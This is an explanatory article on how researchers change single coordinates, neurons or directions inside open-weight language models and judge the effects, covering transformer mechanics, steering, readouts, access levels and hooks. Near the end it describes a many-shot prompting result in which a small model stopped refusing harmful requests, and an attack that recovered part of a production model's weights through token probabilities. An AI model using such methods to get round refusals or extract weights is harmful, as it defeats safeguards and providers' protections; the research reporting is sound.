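# Changing single dimensions inside open-weight language models: methods, access, and the difficulty of checking the results

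## What a dimension is inside a language model

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes how likely each item of a fixed vocabulary is to come next. As it processes a text, it represents the text as long lists of numbers. The numbers are its activations, each list is a vector, and people loosely call each entry in a vector a dimension. Researchers can change one of these entries while the model runs, let it write, and try to work out from the writing what the entry stands for. They normally use an open-weight model for this, meaning one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, whether or not the developer has also published the training data and code.

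Park, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Your AI, On a Dial*, ran an experiment of this kind on investment advice. They gave Mistral-Small-24B, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral, short items of evidence about Walmart, half favourable and half unfavourable, and asked it whether to buy or sell the stock, and why. The unaltered model answered "buy", giving as its reason that digital advertising and better sales outweighed supply-chain trouble. Park and colleagues then added 22 to a single number in layer 28 of 40, at every token of the prompt and the answer, and ran the same prompt again. This time the model answered "sell", and its reason mentioned only supply-chain issues and operational disruptions.

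Park and colleagues chose that number by screening the model for numbers that affected its choice between buying and selling, then keeping the one that gave the most accurate control. The case therefore shows that such a number can exist, but not what changing an arbitrary one would do. The researchers also used greedy decoding, in which the model writes its most probable token at each step, so random sampling could not have caused the flip.

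In an older experiment, described in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a recurrent network, a type of model that predates transformers, on 82 million Amazon reviews. They fixed one of its 4,096 units at +1 or −1 and generated new reviews by random sampling. The network produced praise at +1, while every sample at −1 contained complaints, though some cheerful sentences appeared among them.

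### One token's way through a transformer

Nearly all current large language models are transformers. A transformer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. One example is the last token before the Mistral model has to write "buy" or "sell".

The model looks up each token in its embedding matrix, a table with one row for each vocabulary item, and copies out the token's row, which is the token embedding. *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline, 2025) points out that the table consists of weights, not activations, so the row for "winter" is the same in every text.

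The copied row becomes the starting value of the residual stream, the vector that the model carries from layer to layer for each token. Course notes from the Bau Lab, an interpretability group at Northeastern University, trace the idea to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* by Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021). Each layer adds two vectors to the stream. In a slightly simplified form of the notation that Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, use:

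rᵢ = rᵢ₋₁ + aᵢ + mᵢ, with r₀ = e

Here e is the token embedding, aᵢ is the output of the attention block in layer i, and mᵢ is the output of its feed-forward block, or MLP. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, in this case the evidence about Walmart. The MLP works on one token's vector at a time. Layers can only add to the stream, so to remove something an earlier layer wrote, a later layer has to add its negative.

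Before each block, the model normalizes the stream. In Llama-type models, it divides every coordinate xⱼ by √(ε + the mean of all the squared coordinates), where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero, and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned factor. Each block's output therefore depends on the proportions between the coordinates and hardly at all on the vector's overall length. As a result, a change of fixed size has less effect when the rest of the vector is long.

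The MLP expands the normalized vector into a longer list of hidden numbers h₁, h₂ and so on, called neurons. In the older model GPT-2, the network computes each neuron by taking a weighted sum of the stream's normalized coordinates and passing it through a curve that flattens negative values to nearly zero. Each neuron n also has a fixed output vector wₙ, and the MLP's output is the sum of all the hₙwₙ. Park and colleagues changed one of the hₙ. Adding 22 to it adds 22·wₙ to the residual stream. Because almost all of wₙ's entries are nonzero, changing one neuron changes almost every coordinate of the stream, which has 3,840 to 5,120 coordinates in the five models they tested.

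After the last layer, the model normalizes the stream once more and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which holds one vector uᵥ for each vocabulary item v. The dot product of uᵥ with the normalized stream is that item's score, or logit. Exponentiating the logits and dividing each result by the sum of all the results gives the probabilities. The software then samples a token from these probabilities or takes the most probable one, appends it to the text, and runs the model again. To flip the Walmart decision, the added vector had to raise the logit of "sell" above that of "buy". Part of the effect goes directly from wₙ to the unembedding, and the rest passes through the later layers and through earlier tokens, whose streams also carry the change.

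The new rationale is weaker evidence than it looks because the Mistral model wrote its decision before its reason. The word "sell" was already in the text when the model generated the reason, and that alone might explain why the reason was more pessimistic. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B provides a better test because it reasons at length before answering. When Park and colleagues shifted a neuron in that model, its reasoning about Exxon Mobil matched the unaltered version for 831 characters, then diverged by giving different weight to the same evidence, before any decision appeared.

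### Four kinds of number

"Dimension" can mean at least four things in this literature, and a claim about one need not hold for the others.

A coordinate of a token embedding is a stored weight. Changing it alters only the input representation of one vocabulary item, wherever that item occurs. A coordinate of the residual stream is an activation. It starts from the embedding coordinate with the same index, but after a few layers it depends on everything earlier in the text, so an experimenter has to specify a layer as well as an index. The neurons in an MLP layer are a separate, larger set, and each affects the residual stream only through its output vector.

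The fourth kind is not in the model at all. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that researchers train to rewrite the first network's activations as a few active entries from a much longer list. It takes an activation vector x and computes

f = g(W(x − b) + c)

where W, b and c are learned and g is typically a function that sets negative numbers to zero. It then tries to rebuild x as a sum of learned directions, one for each entry of f that is not zero. Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing such entries, lists an SAE for the last layer of Llama 3.1 8B with 32,768 of them, eight times as many as the stream has coordinates. Turning up one entry moves all the stream's coordinates together in fixed proportions. The rebuilding is never exact, and Arora and colleagues count the unexplained remainder among their reasons for going back to neurons.

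Researchers in this field often use Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta. The model has 32 layers and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's description of the series. Its embedding matrix alone holds more than 500 million numbers. *Atomic Literary Styling* (2025) gives figures for GPT-2 Medium, which is small enough to study on a free online GPU.

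| Model | Layers | Residual coordinates | Neurons per layer | Neurons in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 24 | 1,024 | 4,096 | 98,304 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 4,096 | 14,336 | 458,752 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 126 | 16,384 | 53,248 | 6,709,248 |

The figure 4,096 can confuse readers of these papers because it is the number of neurons per layer in one model and the width of the stream in another. For some larger models, counting neurons also takes more than multiplying the neurons in one MLP by the number of layers. *LIMINAL* (2025), a study of how fast models generate text, reports that DeepSeek V3 has 61 layers and a stream of 7,168 coordinates. But most of its layers replace the single MLP with a mixture of experts, a set of separate MLPs of which each token passes through only a few.

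### Coordinates and directions

A coordinate is one entry of a vector as the model stores it. A direction is any line through the space, and it usually mixes many coordinates. Suppose a toy model has a stream of only two coordinates, x and y, and the politeness of a text lies along the diagonal, at 45 degrees to both axes. The unit vector in that direction is (0.71, 0.71), so a point's politeness is 0.71x + 0.71y. Suppose past tense lies along the other diagonal, so a point's past-tense value is 0.71x − 0.71y.

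At the point (3, 1), politeness is 2.8 and past tense is 1.4. Raising x by 1 raises both by 0.71. The sampled text becomes more polite and also shifts toward the past tense, so someone who sees only the samples might label x "courteous reminiscence". Measuring x without changing it doesn't separate the two properties either, because x is 3 both for a very polite text with no pull toward the past tense, at (3, 3), and for a past-tense text that isn't particularly polite, at (3, −3). To raise politeness by one unit without changing past tense, the experimenter has to add 0.71 to both coordinates.

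Turning the axes by 45 degrees would give each concept its own axis. De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) base their tests in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* on the fact that such a rotation preserves every distance between points. We therefore cannot tell from the layout of the points which axes are the right ones.

In a real model the dilution can be much worse than in the toy. If a concept were spread evenly over the 4,096 coordinates of Llama 3.1 8B, its unit vector would have entries of size 1/√4096 = 1/64. Moving one unit along a single coordinate would then move the text only 1/64 of a unit along the concept. Many researchers therefore add a whole vector instead, which is called steering. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), for example, changes the stream h to h′ = h + αΔd, where d is the direction that separates two languages, Δ is the average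 distance between them along d, and α sets the strength.

The architecture gives the stored axes special standing for neurons, because the nonlinear curve acts on each neuron separately and rotating the list before that step would change the result. The residual stream has no such step. In principle, one could merge the learned factors of the normalization into the neighbouring matrices, rotate the stream, and counter-rotate every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, and the model would produce the same text. Axes that differ measurably from randomly rotated ones are called a privileged basis. By this argument the stream should lack one, but Anthropic's interpretability team noted in 2023 that recent work had contradicted this prediction, and de Varda and colleagues find the stream's axes in 12 models somewhat more meaningful than random axes.

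### Polysemanticity and superposition

A neuron or coordinate is polysemantic if it responds to several apparently unrelated things. Kozlowski and colleagues give the example of a neuron associated with both "car" and "cat". The word "apparently" is needed because someone who has only a list of texts that activate this neuron cannot tell whether it serves two purposes or follows one rule they have missed, such as responding to words that begin with "ca". A polysemantic axis can still be meaningful. De Varda and colleagues argue that a unit that codes for several things may still favour some of them more strongly than a random mixture of all units would.

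According to the superposition hypothesis, polysemanticity arises because a model stores more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. Three features fit into a plane if their directions are 120 degrees apart. When one feature is on at strength 1, a reading along either of the other directions gives −0.5, and a function that sets negative values to zero removes this interference. When two features are on together, each reads 0.5 instead of 1, so the scheme works well only if features seldom occur together. High-dimensional spaces have far more room, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a dot product of only about 1/64. If models use superposition, most neurons should look polysemantic. But polysemantic neurons don't imply superposition. In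 the toy model above, both coordinates mix politeness with tense, even though the two features fit into two dimensions without overlapping.

### Latent semantic space

A "latent semantic space" is one of these vector spaces treated as a map of meaning. It is latent because training produced its axes and nobody chose or labelled them. The claim that it is semantic needs evidence. Cosine similarity is the usual measure of nearness in the space. It is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths, and it equals 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones.

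Training rewards a model for predicting the next token, not for sorting words as people would. Although "hot" and "cold" are opposites, their embeddings may end up close together because the words fit into many of the same sentences. Some human concepts have no embedding of their own. Survey respondents had rated 360 words, but Kozlowski and colleagues had to drop 59 of them because the models' vocabularies split those words into several tokens. The word "bank" has one embedding for all its meanings, but later in the network the representations of a river bank and a savings bank can be far apart.

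For the remaining 301 words, Kozlowski and colleagues compared embeddings from Google's open-weight Gemma 3 models with human judgement. They built 28 directions from pairs of opposites such as kind and cruel, measured where each word fell along each direction, and correlated these positions with the survey ratings. The correlations ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, so the embeddings account for between about a tenth and a half of the variation in the ratings. Part of the unexplained variation is noise, since only about 24 people rated each word on each scale. The researchers chose the directions from human categories, so the figures do not show that a direction picked without such guidance would match any category.

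The directions also overlap, so moving a word along one can shift it along others. When Kozlowski and colleagues moved the embedding of "winter" toward "beautiful", the model also became more likely to call winter kind. These side effects grew in proportion to the cosine similarity between the two directions. In people's ratings, too, words that score high on one pleasant quality tend to score high on others. When the researchers applied a transformation that separates correlated directions, the match with human ratings fell by about 20 percent.

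## How one dimension is changed and the result sampled

The experiment compares two sets of texts. A model writes one set as usual and the other with a single internal number altered, while the prompts and settings stay the same. Any difference between the sets that goes beyond the ordinary variation of sampling comes from the alteration. For a coordinate of the residual stream, the steps are:

1. Choose a layer ℓ, a coordinate i, and the token positions at which to make the change.
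2. Choose the prompts and fix the settings: the temperature, the length of each continuation, and the number of continuations.
3. Run the model on a prompt up to the end of layer ℓ. At every chosen position, replace the stream vector h with h′ = h + αeᵢ. Here eᵢ is the vector with a 1 in place i and zeros elsewhere, and α is the size of the change.
4. Let the remaining layers process h′, sample the next token from the resulting probabilities, and append it to the text.
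5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the continuation is long enough, then start the next one.
6. Generate equally many continuations from the same prompts with α = 0.
7. Compare the two sets.

For a neuron, the experimenter edits one hidden number inside the MLP instead, and for a token embedding, one entry of the token's row.

Step 3 can be done in several ways. Adding α preserves the differences between texts, so a coordinate that was higher for one prompt than for another stays higher by the same amount. Clamping sets hᵢ to a constant c, which removes those differences. Zeroing is clamping with c = 0. If a coordinate averages 6 over ordinary text and seldom strays more than 1 from that, zeroing moves it far outside its usual range, and the average would be a better stand-in for "absent". *The Signs Were Always There* (Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang, 2026) describes flipping the sign of a coordinate,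 which moves it by twice its magnitude.

### The sentiment neuron

The 2017 experiment on the review-writing network is an early example of this procedure, with a clamp in step 3. To find the unit to change, Radford and colleagues first trained a classifier to label reviews as positive or negative from the network's units, with a penalty that pushed it to rely on few of them. One unit stood out, and a simple threshold on it labelled 92.30 percent of IMDB film reviews correctly, against 92.88 percent for a classifier that used all the units.

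Radford and colleagues then fixed the unit's value and had the network generate text one byte (roughly one letter) at a time, holding the value at every step. OpenAI's *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017) calls this "a direct dial" for the tone of the text. Holding the value probably mattered, because it normally changes as the text continues, and a single overwrite at the start of a review might have faded within a few words. In a sentence complaining that "99.8 percent of that got lost in the film", for example, the value falls after "lost" and falls further at the end of the sentence.

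Radford and colleagues print five samples for each setting and none from the unaltered network. The training data contained over five times as many five-star as one-star reviews, so the unaltered network would probably have written mostly praise anyway. The complaints are therefore much better evidence of the change's effect than the praise is. Radford and colleagues suggest that the same imbalance may explain the cheerful sentences among the negative samples, such as "Great little item."

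In a later study, *On Interpretability and Feature Representations* (2019), Donnelly and Roegiest removed the sentiment unit from the classifier's inputs and retrained the classifier. Its accuracy on short film reviews was 91.87 percent without the unit and 91.76 percent with it. They also trained 1,000 classifiers on 100 randomly chosen units each, and most of these beat a classifier that had only the sentiment unit. So plenty of information about sentiment lies elsewhere in the network. This does not contradict the generation experiment, since Donnelly and Roegiest removed the unit from a classifier, not from the network while it was generating text. But a change in the samples shows only what a unit can do to the text, and other units may carry the same information.

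### Size, position and temperature

The value of α means little unless the reader knows how much the coordinate usually varies. If one coordinate has a standard deviation of 0.2 over ordinary text and another has a standard deviation of 5, adding 4 moves the first by 20 standard deviations and the second by less than one. Park and colleagues added 22 to a neuron in the Walmart experiment, and whether that was a large step depends on how much that neuron usually varies. Researchers can solve this by recording the coordinate over a few thousand tokens of ordinary text and stating α in standard deviations.

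Studies that add whole vectors usually measure the step against the length of the stream vector instead. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) uses

h′ = h + α·r·v

where v is a direction of length 1 and r is the typical length of the stream vector at that layer. Putting eᵢ in place of v gives the single-coordinate version. *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (2026) sets its steps at 1, 2.5 and 5 percent of each token's own vector length. The two scales answer different questions. Standard deviations tell the experimenter whether the coordinate ever takes such a value by itself, and the share of the length tells them how much of what the next layer reads has changed. It is worth reporting both.

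The effect also depends on which token positions are changed. The introspection study changes only the tokens of one sentence in a numbered list, but attention blocks in later layers can carry the disturbance to the tokens that follow. Generation software normally stores what the attention blocks computed for earlier tokens, so a change to the prompt's tokens keeps affecting the continuation even if the experimenter doesn't change the new tokens. Changing every token, as Park and colleagues did, has a stronger effect but makes the disturbance more likely to build up until the text breaks down.

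The software divides all the logits by a number T, the temperature, before turning them into probabilities. If two tokens have equal logits and a change puts one 0.4 ahead, the odds in its favor become 1.5 to 1 at T = 1 and 2.2 to 1 at T = 0.5. With greedy decoding, the limit as T approaches zero, a change has no visible effect until it puts a new token in first place, and then that token is always chosen. Greedy decoding is therefore good for finding the point at which a decision flips, while sampling at T = 1 is better for finding weak tendencies, provided there are enough samples. Ten continuations will reveal a swing from praise to complaint, but not a 50% increase in a word's frequency.

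### A worked example at the last layer

After the last layer, only normalization and the unembedding are applied to the stream to produce the logits, so the effect of a change there can be calculated directly. In a hypothetical example, the stream vector has 4,096 coordinates and a root mean square of 1, so its length is √4096 = 64. Coordinate hᵢ is 0, and the learned factors of the normalization all equal 1. The unembedding vector of the token "rain" has the entry 0.1 in place i, that of "snow" has a 0 there, and the two tokens start with equal logits.

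Adding α to coordinate i raises the root mean square from 1 to

s = √(1 + α²/4096)

and normalization divides every coordinate by s. "Rain" therefore ends up ahead of "snow" by 0.1·α/s.

| α | Share of vector length | Angle by which the vector turns | Shrinkage of every other coordinate | Lead of "rain" in logits | Odds of "rain" against "snow" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.64 | 1% | 0.6° | 0.005% | 0.06 | 1.07 |
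| 4 | 6% | 3.6° | 0.2% | 0.40 | 1.5 |
| 40 | 63% | 32° | 15% | 3.4 | 30 |
| 400 | 625% | 81° | 84% | 6.3 | 555 |

Setting α = 4 comes close to changing only one dimension. If "rain" and "snow" were the only plausible next words, the probability of "rain" would rise from 50 to 60 percent.

With α = 40, every other coordinate shrinks by 15 percent, and so do all the logit differences that don't depend on coordinate i. A token that led another by 5 now leads by only 4.2, so its odds against the other fall from 148:1 to 69:1. Raising the temperature from 1 to 1.18 would have the same effect. The samples will become more erratic whichever coordinate the experimenter picks, and a reader might mistake this added randomness for what the coordinate represents.

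The normalized coordinate also cannot exceed 64, however large α becomes, so "rain" can never lead by more than 6.4. Near that limit, the model has lost nearly everything else it had computed about the text.

Every token's unembedding vector has an entry in place i, not just the one for "rain", so the same change raises thousands of logits and lowers thousands of others. The tokens whose logits rise don't have to share a meaning.

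### Readouts

Comparing the two conditions takes the least compute when the experimenter reads the logits directly, without sampling. This gives an exact answer for a given prompt and can detect shifts far too small to notice in sampled texts, but the experimenter has to know which tokens to watch. *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* measures the margin between the candidate words for a sentiment label. It also shows why a margin needs a baseline. A direction for pleasantness, taken from the model's emotion vectors, shifted the margin less than the most effective of 50 random directions did. After a denoising step, it shifted the margin more than any of the 50.

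When the experimenter does not know what to watch, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence summarizes the change over the whole vocabulary. If p is the unaltered probability of each token and q the altered one, it is

KL = Σ p·ln(p/q)

summed over all tokens, in units called nats. It is zero when nothing has changed. The shift of "rain" from 50 to 60 percent comes to 0.02 nats. The measure says how much the prediction moved and leaves open what it moved toward, so it can pick out coordinates that deserve a closer look but cannot name them.

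Naming the effect of a change requires sampled text. One option is to count themes, such as the share of continuations that mention weather, with and without the change. Researchers should choose the words to count before reading the samples, because some word will always differ by chance between two large sets of text. Another option is to have a second language model judge the samples. Nalagatla and colleagues used a judge to score whether a target concept was present and whether the text was still fluent. By that standard, they brought a chosen concept into fluent text 60 to 77 percent of the time across four models, though they did it by adding a pattern over many dimensions at once. The fluency score is important because incoherent text will mention many things, and some of it would otherwise count as hits.

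Some studies measure the effect of a change inside the model instead of in generated text. *Do LLMs "Feel"?* (2025) zeroes neurons and measures how far the residual stream then points along an emotion direction, summed over the layers. This shows that the neurons contribute to that direction, but not whether a reader would notice any difference in the output.

### Stable regions and response curves

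The arithmetic of the worked example does not hold for a change made at an earlier layer, because the attention blocks and MLPs that follow can damp or amplify the change. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, measured this effect in models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They took two prompts that differed only in the last word, such as "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same prompt with "in" in place of "very". They recorded the stream vectors at that word after the first layer, A for the first prompt and B for the second. Then they ran the first prompt again with A + t(B − A) in place of A, for 50 values of t between 0 and 1, and measured how far the vector at the end of the network moved.

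For pairs like this one, the curve was flat, jumped, and was flat again. For pairs with similar meanings, such as a cloud of "mist" and a cloud of "dust", it rose in a nearly straight line. Janiak and colleagues conclude that the stream contains stable regions, where small changes barely affect the output, and that the output changes abruptly at their boundaries. Networks with random weights gave almost straight lines, and the jumps were sharper in larger models and after more training. They noted Gemma as an exception, but later work found flat stretches in Gemma-2-9B too.

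A coordinate that has no effect at α = 2 may still matter at α = 10, so a sweep over many values of α is a better test than a single value. When the output jumps, the new theme may depend more on the region across the boundary than on the coordinate, since different pushes could cross the same boundary and yield similar texts.

Small changes still have an effect in the "flat" region. Luick (2024), in *Universal Response and Emergence of Induction in LLMs*, shrank the input vector of a single token by a small fraction ε and found that the response at the end of the network was proportional to ε, as long as ε stayed below about 0.1. This held in three models and for sequences of random tokens. The two findings are consistent if the curve has a shallow slope near the starting point and a steep one at the boundary. The probabilities still shift on the shallow part, and this can be detected with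 precise readouts such as logits but not with samples.

The effect of a change also depends on the starting vector. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) reports that the flat stretches are more pronounced around vectors the model produced than around random or artificially assembled ones. A second change made on top of a large first one may therefore affect the output more readily. Comparisons with a "random" direction can also mislead if that direction runs from the current vector toward the vector of some other text. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) points out that such a direction contains the negative of the current vector. Moving along it partly erases what the model is processing, so the output changes more than it does along the difference between two unrelated texts.

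Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, compared several kinds of direction. They made the change after layer 2 and measured the response at the second-to-last layer. To keep the length of the vector out of the comparison, they turned it instead of adding to it:

h′ = cos(θ)·h + sin(θ)·‖h‖·d

where ‖h‖ is the length of h, and d is the part of the chosen direction that is perpendicular to h, scaled to length 1. Their difference-of-means directions came from matched prompts, for example the average vector for sentences like "He ran home" minus the average for sentences like "She ran home". They also tested directions from a sparse autoencoder, random directions, and averaged differences between randomly paired web texts.

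In Gemma-2-9B, the wealth and gender directions moved the later layers more than random directions did at every angle, as measured by the median over 30 short prompts. But at any given angle, the pattern was guaranteed to hold for only 63 percent of individual prompts, so a response curve from one prompt is weak evidence.

Their main test checks whether the network responds to particular directions or only to the size of the push. They measure the angle at which the response crosses a threshold for each of two directions and for mixtures of the two. If neither direction is special, an even mixture should cross the threshold at the same distance as the pure directions, once each direction is scaled by its own threshold angle. If the pure directions are special, the mixture has to be pushed further. They summarize the result as an exponent p, which equals 2 if neither direction is special and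 is larger if the pure directions are. The median p was 2.30 for difference-of-means directions, 2.19 for the autoencoder's directions and 2.02 for random ones.

These exponents imply small differences in distance. With p = 2.30, an even mixture has to be pushed about 5 percent further than a pure direction, with 2.19 about 3 percent, and with 2.02 hardly further at all. The effect for difference-of-means directions appeared in all six models (1.7 to 9 billion parameters), while the autoencoder result comes from Gemma-2-9B alone. Because of the scaling, p does not measure how far one has to push along a pure direction before anything happens.

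Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found that p fell steadily toward 2 as they turned the difference-of-means directions toward random ones. They did not test stored coordinates. But a single coordinate barely overlaps with a concept spread evenly across coordinates, so by this measure a typical coordinate should behave much like a random direction, though particular coordinates could be exceptions.

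They also give examples of the resulting text. From the prompt "The other day I met someone who", a turn of 30 degrees toward poverty produced a story about a man with no money for food, and a turn of 20 degrees toward the feminine produced one about a girl with earrings. They add that interpretable steering alone does not establish that a direction is one of the model's own features. In the worked example's vector, 30 degrees corresponds to α = 37, so even a well-chosen direction needed a push large enough to shrink every other coordinate noticeably.

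The strength of a change can also be set by the number of coordinates changed. Nalagatla and colleagues gave each concept a set of stream coordinates whose signs tend to agree on words for that concept, and flipped those signs while the model ran. The logits of the concept's words fell by 5 to 22 on average, depending on the model, but only once the number of flipped coordinates passed roughly 200 to 500. Flipping random coordinates had no effect. They take this to mean that the effect comes from a group of coordinates rather than any single one.

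Distance may explain part of that threshold. If all 4,096 coordinates had size 1, flipping one would turn the vector by less than 2 degrees, flipping 200 would turn it by 26, and flipping 500 would turn it by 41. The random flips show that distance alone is not enough, but we cannot tell from the experiment what pushing a single coordinate equally far would do.

For neurons, the count can be much lower. *Do LLMs "Feel"?* ranked neurons beforehand, then zeroed the highest-ranked ones in each layer at the last token. Zeroing two to four per layer caused most of the drop in the emotion score, and zeroing up to 128 per layer added little. Since every layer was included, even the smallest intervention covered dozens of neurons across the network.

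### Changes that show up several tokens later

A change can alter the text without changing the next token. To study this, *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (Guda, 2026) sorts the residual stream's directions according to how they relate to the model's current prediction. The prediction direction is the unembedding vector of the token that the model currently ranks first. Guda removes this direction from the stream vectors of many prompts and looks for the directions along which the remainders differ most. The top 12 form a group called D, and the next 16 form S. The remaining thousands of dimensions form F.

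The prediction direction is nearly perpendicular to the directions along which prompts differ most, at an average angle of 84 to 87 degrees. The effective number of dimensions in D does not grow with the width of the stream. On questions with one-word answers, it was about 4 across ten instruction-tuned models whose streams range from 2,880 to 8,192 coordinates.

Guda then scrambled one group at a time by applying a random rotation within it. Guda applied the rotation at about 70 percent of each model's depth, at every generated token, while the ten models continued 80 story openings. Guda then compared each continuation with the unaltered one and noted where the two first differed.

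| Scrambled group | Tokens that matched before the first difference (mean) | Continuations that differed at the first token | Continuations that became a different kind of response |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 1.17 | 64% | 42.3% |
| S | 5.63 | 28% | 8.8% |

The means exclude continuations that never changed. A different kind of response might be writing advice or a list instead of the story the unaltered model would have told. After scrambling S, the model mostly still told the story, but differently. D came before S in all ten models, and scrambling 12 random directions had a weaker effect than either.

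Guda suggests that models separate directions that affect immediate output from directions that affect future output. The delay may also have a simpler explanation, which is that scrambling S disturbs the model less. D has more variance than S by construction, so scrambling D probably moves the stream further. A smaller disturbance changes the output only when two tokens are nearly tied, which does not happen at every word. If this explains the delay, S need not hold anything like a plan for later words.

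Both accounts imply that samples should run well past the first token. An experimenter who looked only at the next token would have missed the effect of scrambling S in about 72 percent of cases. Halving the size of F at an early layer moved the next-token prediction by only 0.047 nats on short-answer questions. When the models continued a more varied set of 84 prompts under the same change, 12 percent of the continuations differed at the first token, but only 39 percent matched the unaltered text throughout. Guda's continuations ran to 64 tokens, which seems a sensible minimum for a change with unknown effects. A single coordinate is far smaller than any of these groups, so the effects of changing it could well take longer to appear.

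Longer samples are harder to interpret. Once one word differs, the model generates everything after it from a different text, and an early chance substitution can send the story in a direction unrelated to the coordinate. Averaging over many continuations helps. The experimenter can also feed the same fixed text to the altered and unaltered models and compare their logits at each position. This shows whether the change still pushes in a consistent direction at, for example, the fortieth token when the words before it are identical.

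The effect also depends on whether the change is made once or at every step. When Guda rotated D once, at about an eighth of the model's depth, D turned by 102 degrees on average. By the second-to-last layer of the seven models without a mixture of experts, it was back within 2 degrees of where it would have been without the rotation. Later layers can evidently undo a one-time change, so making one at an early layer may not change the samples even if the direction matters.

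Persistent changes carry the opposite risk, because they can make the text incoherent. Guda also scrambled up to 64 directions in F along which the stream changes most from one token to the next, and 92 percent of the outputs were fragmentary or incoherent. Scrambling 33 to 51 of F's other prominent directions, the ones along which prompts differ most, had this effect on only 9 percent. An experimenter can conclude from incoherent text that the model needed those directions to write, but can learn very little about what they represent.

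## What access the experiment needs

The experiment requires replacing a number while the model runs, and providers of closed models seldom let outsiders do that. The table lists six levels of access, from weakest to strongest.

| Access | What it permits | Can one change an arbitrary coordinate? |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | Varying the prompt, sampling, counting themes | No |
| Text with token probabilities | Also detecting shifts too small to notice in samples | No |
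| Hosted service with a fixed menu of features | Turning listed features up or down | No |
| Remote code on hosted open weights | Reading and overwriting any activation the host exposes | Yes |
| Downloaded weights | Also editing or retraining the weights, and keeping an unchanged copy | Yes |
| Weights plus training checkpoints, data and several random seeds | Also checking whether a coordinate keeps its role during training and across separate runs | Yes |

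Closed services do not always return token probabilities. A thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, quotes an error message for GPT-5 models that says reasoning models do not support them. In another thread, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a user reports getting token probabilities from both models with reasoning switched off.

A service that returns probabilities can expose part of its model's weights. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered the whole unembedding matrix of two older OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under $20. They also learned the width of the models' streams, 1,024 and 2,048 coordinates respectively. The attack works because the unembedding turns a short vector into a much longer list of logits. Across any number of prompts, the lists from a model with 1,024 coordinates vary in only 1,024 independent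 ways, so an attacker can find the width by counting those ways.

This still doesn't reveal the model's own axes, because rotating the stream and counter-rotating the matrices would leave the logits unchanged. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) describes a refinement that narrows the ambiguity to rotations and reflections. An attacker can therefore reconstruct the space the last layer works in, but cannot tell which direction is coordinate 300, let alone change that coordinate.

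A hosted steering tool allows changes inside the model, but only those on its menu. Neuronpedia's *Fall Update* describes steering for Llama 3.3 70B with a sparse autoencoder from Goodfire, an interpretability company. Turning up one feature on that menu changes many coordinates at once, so a user cannot change a single coordinate alone. A provider may also withdraw a tool, and experiments that depend on it can then no longer be repeated. In February 2026, Goodfire deprecated the interface and API that accompanied its *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders*.

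### Why prompting is no substitute

Someone without internal access can change the prompt, but changing one word changes nearly every coordinate at once. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that almost surely no prompt has exactly the same effect as changing the coordinate directly.

A model accepts only a limited number of tokens, so the number of possible prompts is finite, and each prompt produces one point in the space of activations at a given layer and token. Suppose we add a vector v to the activations for prompt s. Prompt s′ reproduces the result only if

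g = ‖r(s′) − (r(s) + v)‖²

is exactly zero, where r(s′) is the activation for s′, and r(s) is the one that the model computes for s just before the last addition of v. As a function of the model's weights, g is so smooth that it can be zero almost nowhere unless it is zero everywhere. For randomly drawn weights, the probability of a match is therefore zero, and an earlier result about training extends this to trained models. Mishra and colleagues prove it for random vectors and for differences of means. If someone builds a vector specially to force a match at one token, the match almost surely breaks at the next.

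The argument also seems to cover a single stored coordinate, although that is neither a random vector nor a difference of means. If all the weights were zero, every activation would be zero and g would equal α², so g is not zero everywhere.

The theorem rules out a prompt that produces the same activations as steering, but a prompt can still produce similar text. Mishra and colleagues gave Llama 3.2 1B many examples of harmful requests with compliant answers, and after 32 to 64 of them the model often stopped refusing, much as it does under steering. As the number of examples grew, its activations moved further from the steered ones. Because a prompt can produce similar behavior through different activations, a researcher cannot use one to learn what coordinate 300 does. The proof does not cover quantized models, whose weights take only a few possible values, but a test on a 4-bit model gave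 the same result.

### Hooks

Researchers usually change an activation with a hook, a function that runs just before or after a chosen part of the model. The hook receives the numbers at that point and can replace them, and the rest of the model uses the values it returns. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) describes an example in Llama 3.1 8B, where the hook acts just before an MLP layer multiplies its hidden numbers by their output vectors. At the last token of "The truth is the", the hook sets three of the layer's neurons to 10, and the model continues with a word like "lie" instead of "truth".

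NNsight, their open-source library, lets the experimenter write the change as an ordinary assignment. For GPT-2, whose smallest version has 768 coordinates, adding 4 to coordinate 300 after the seventh layer looks like this (the software counts layers from 0):

```
with model.trace(prompt):
    model.transformer.h[6].output[:, :, 300] += 4
    logits = model.output.logits.save()
```

This covers one pass through the model. To keep the change in place while sampling a continuation, the experimenter has to repeat the assignment at each generation step. The library provides a loop for this.

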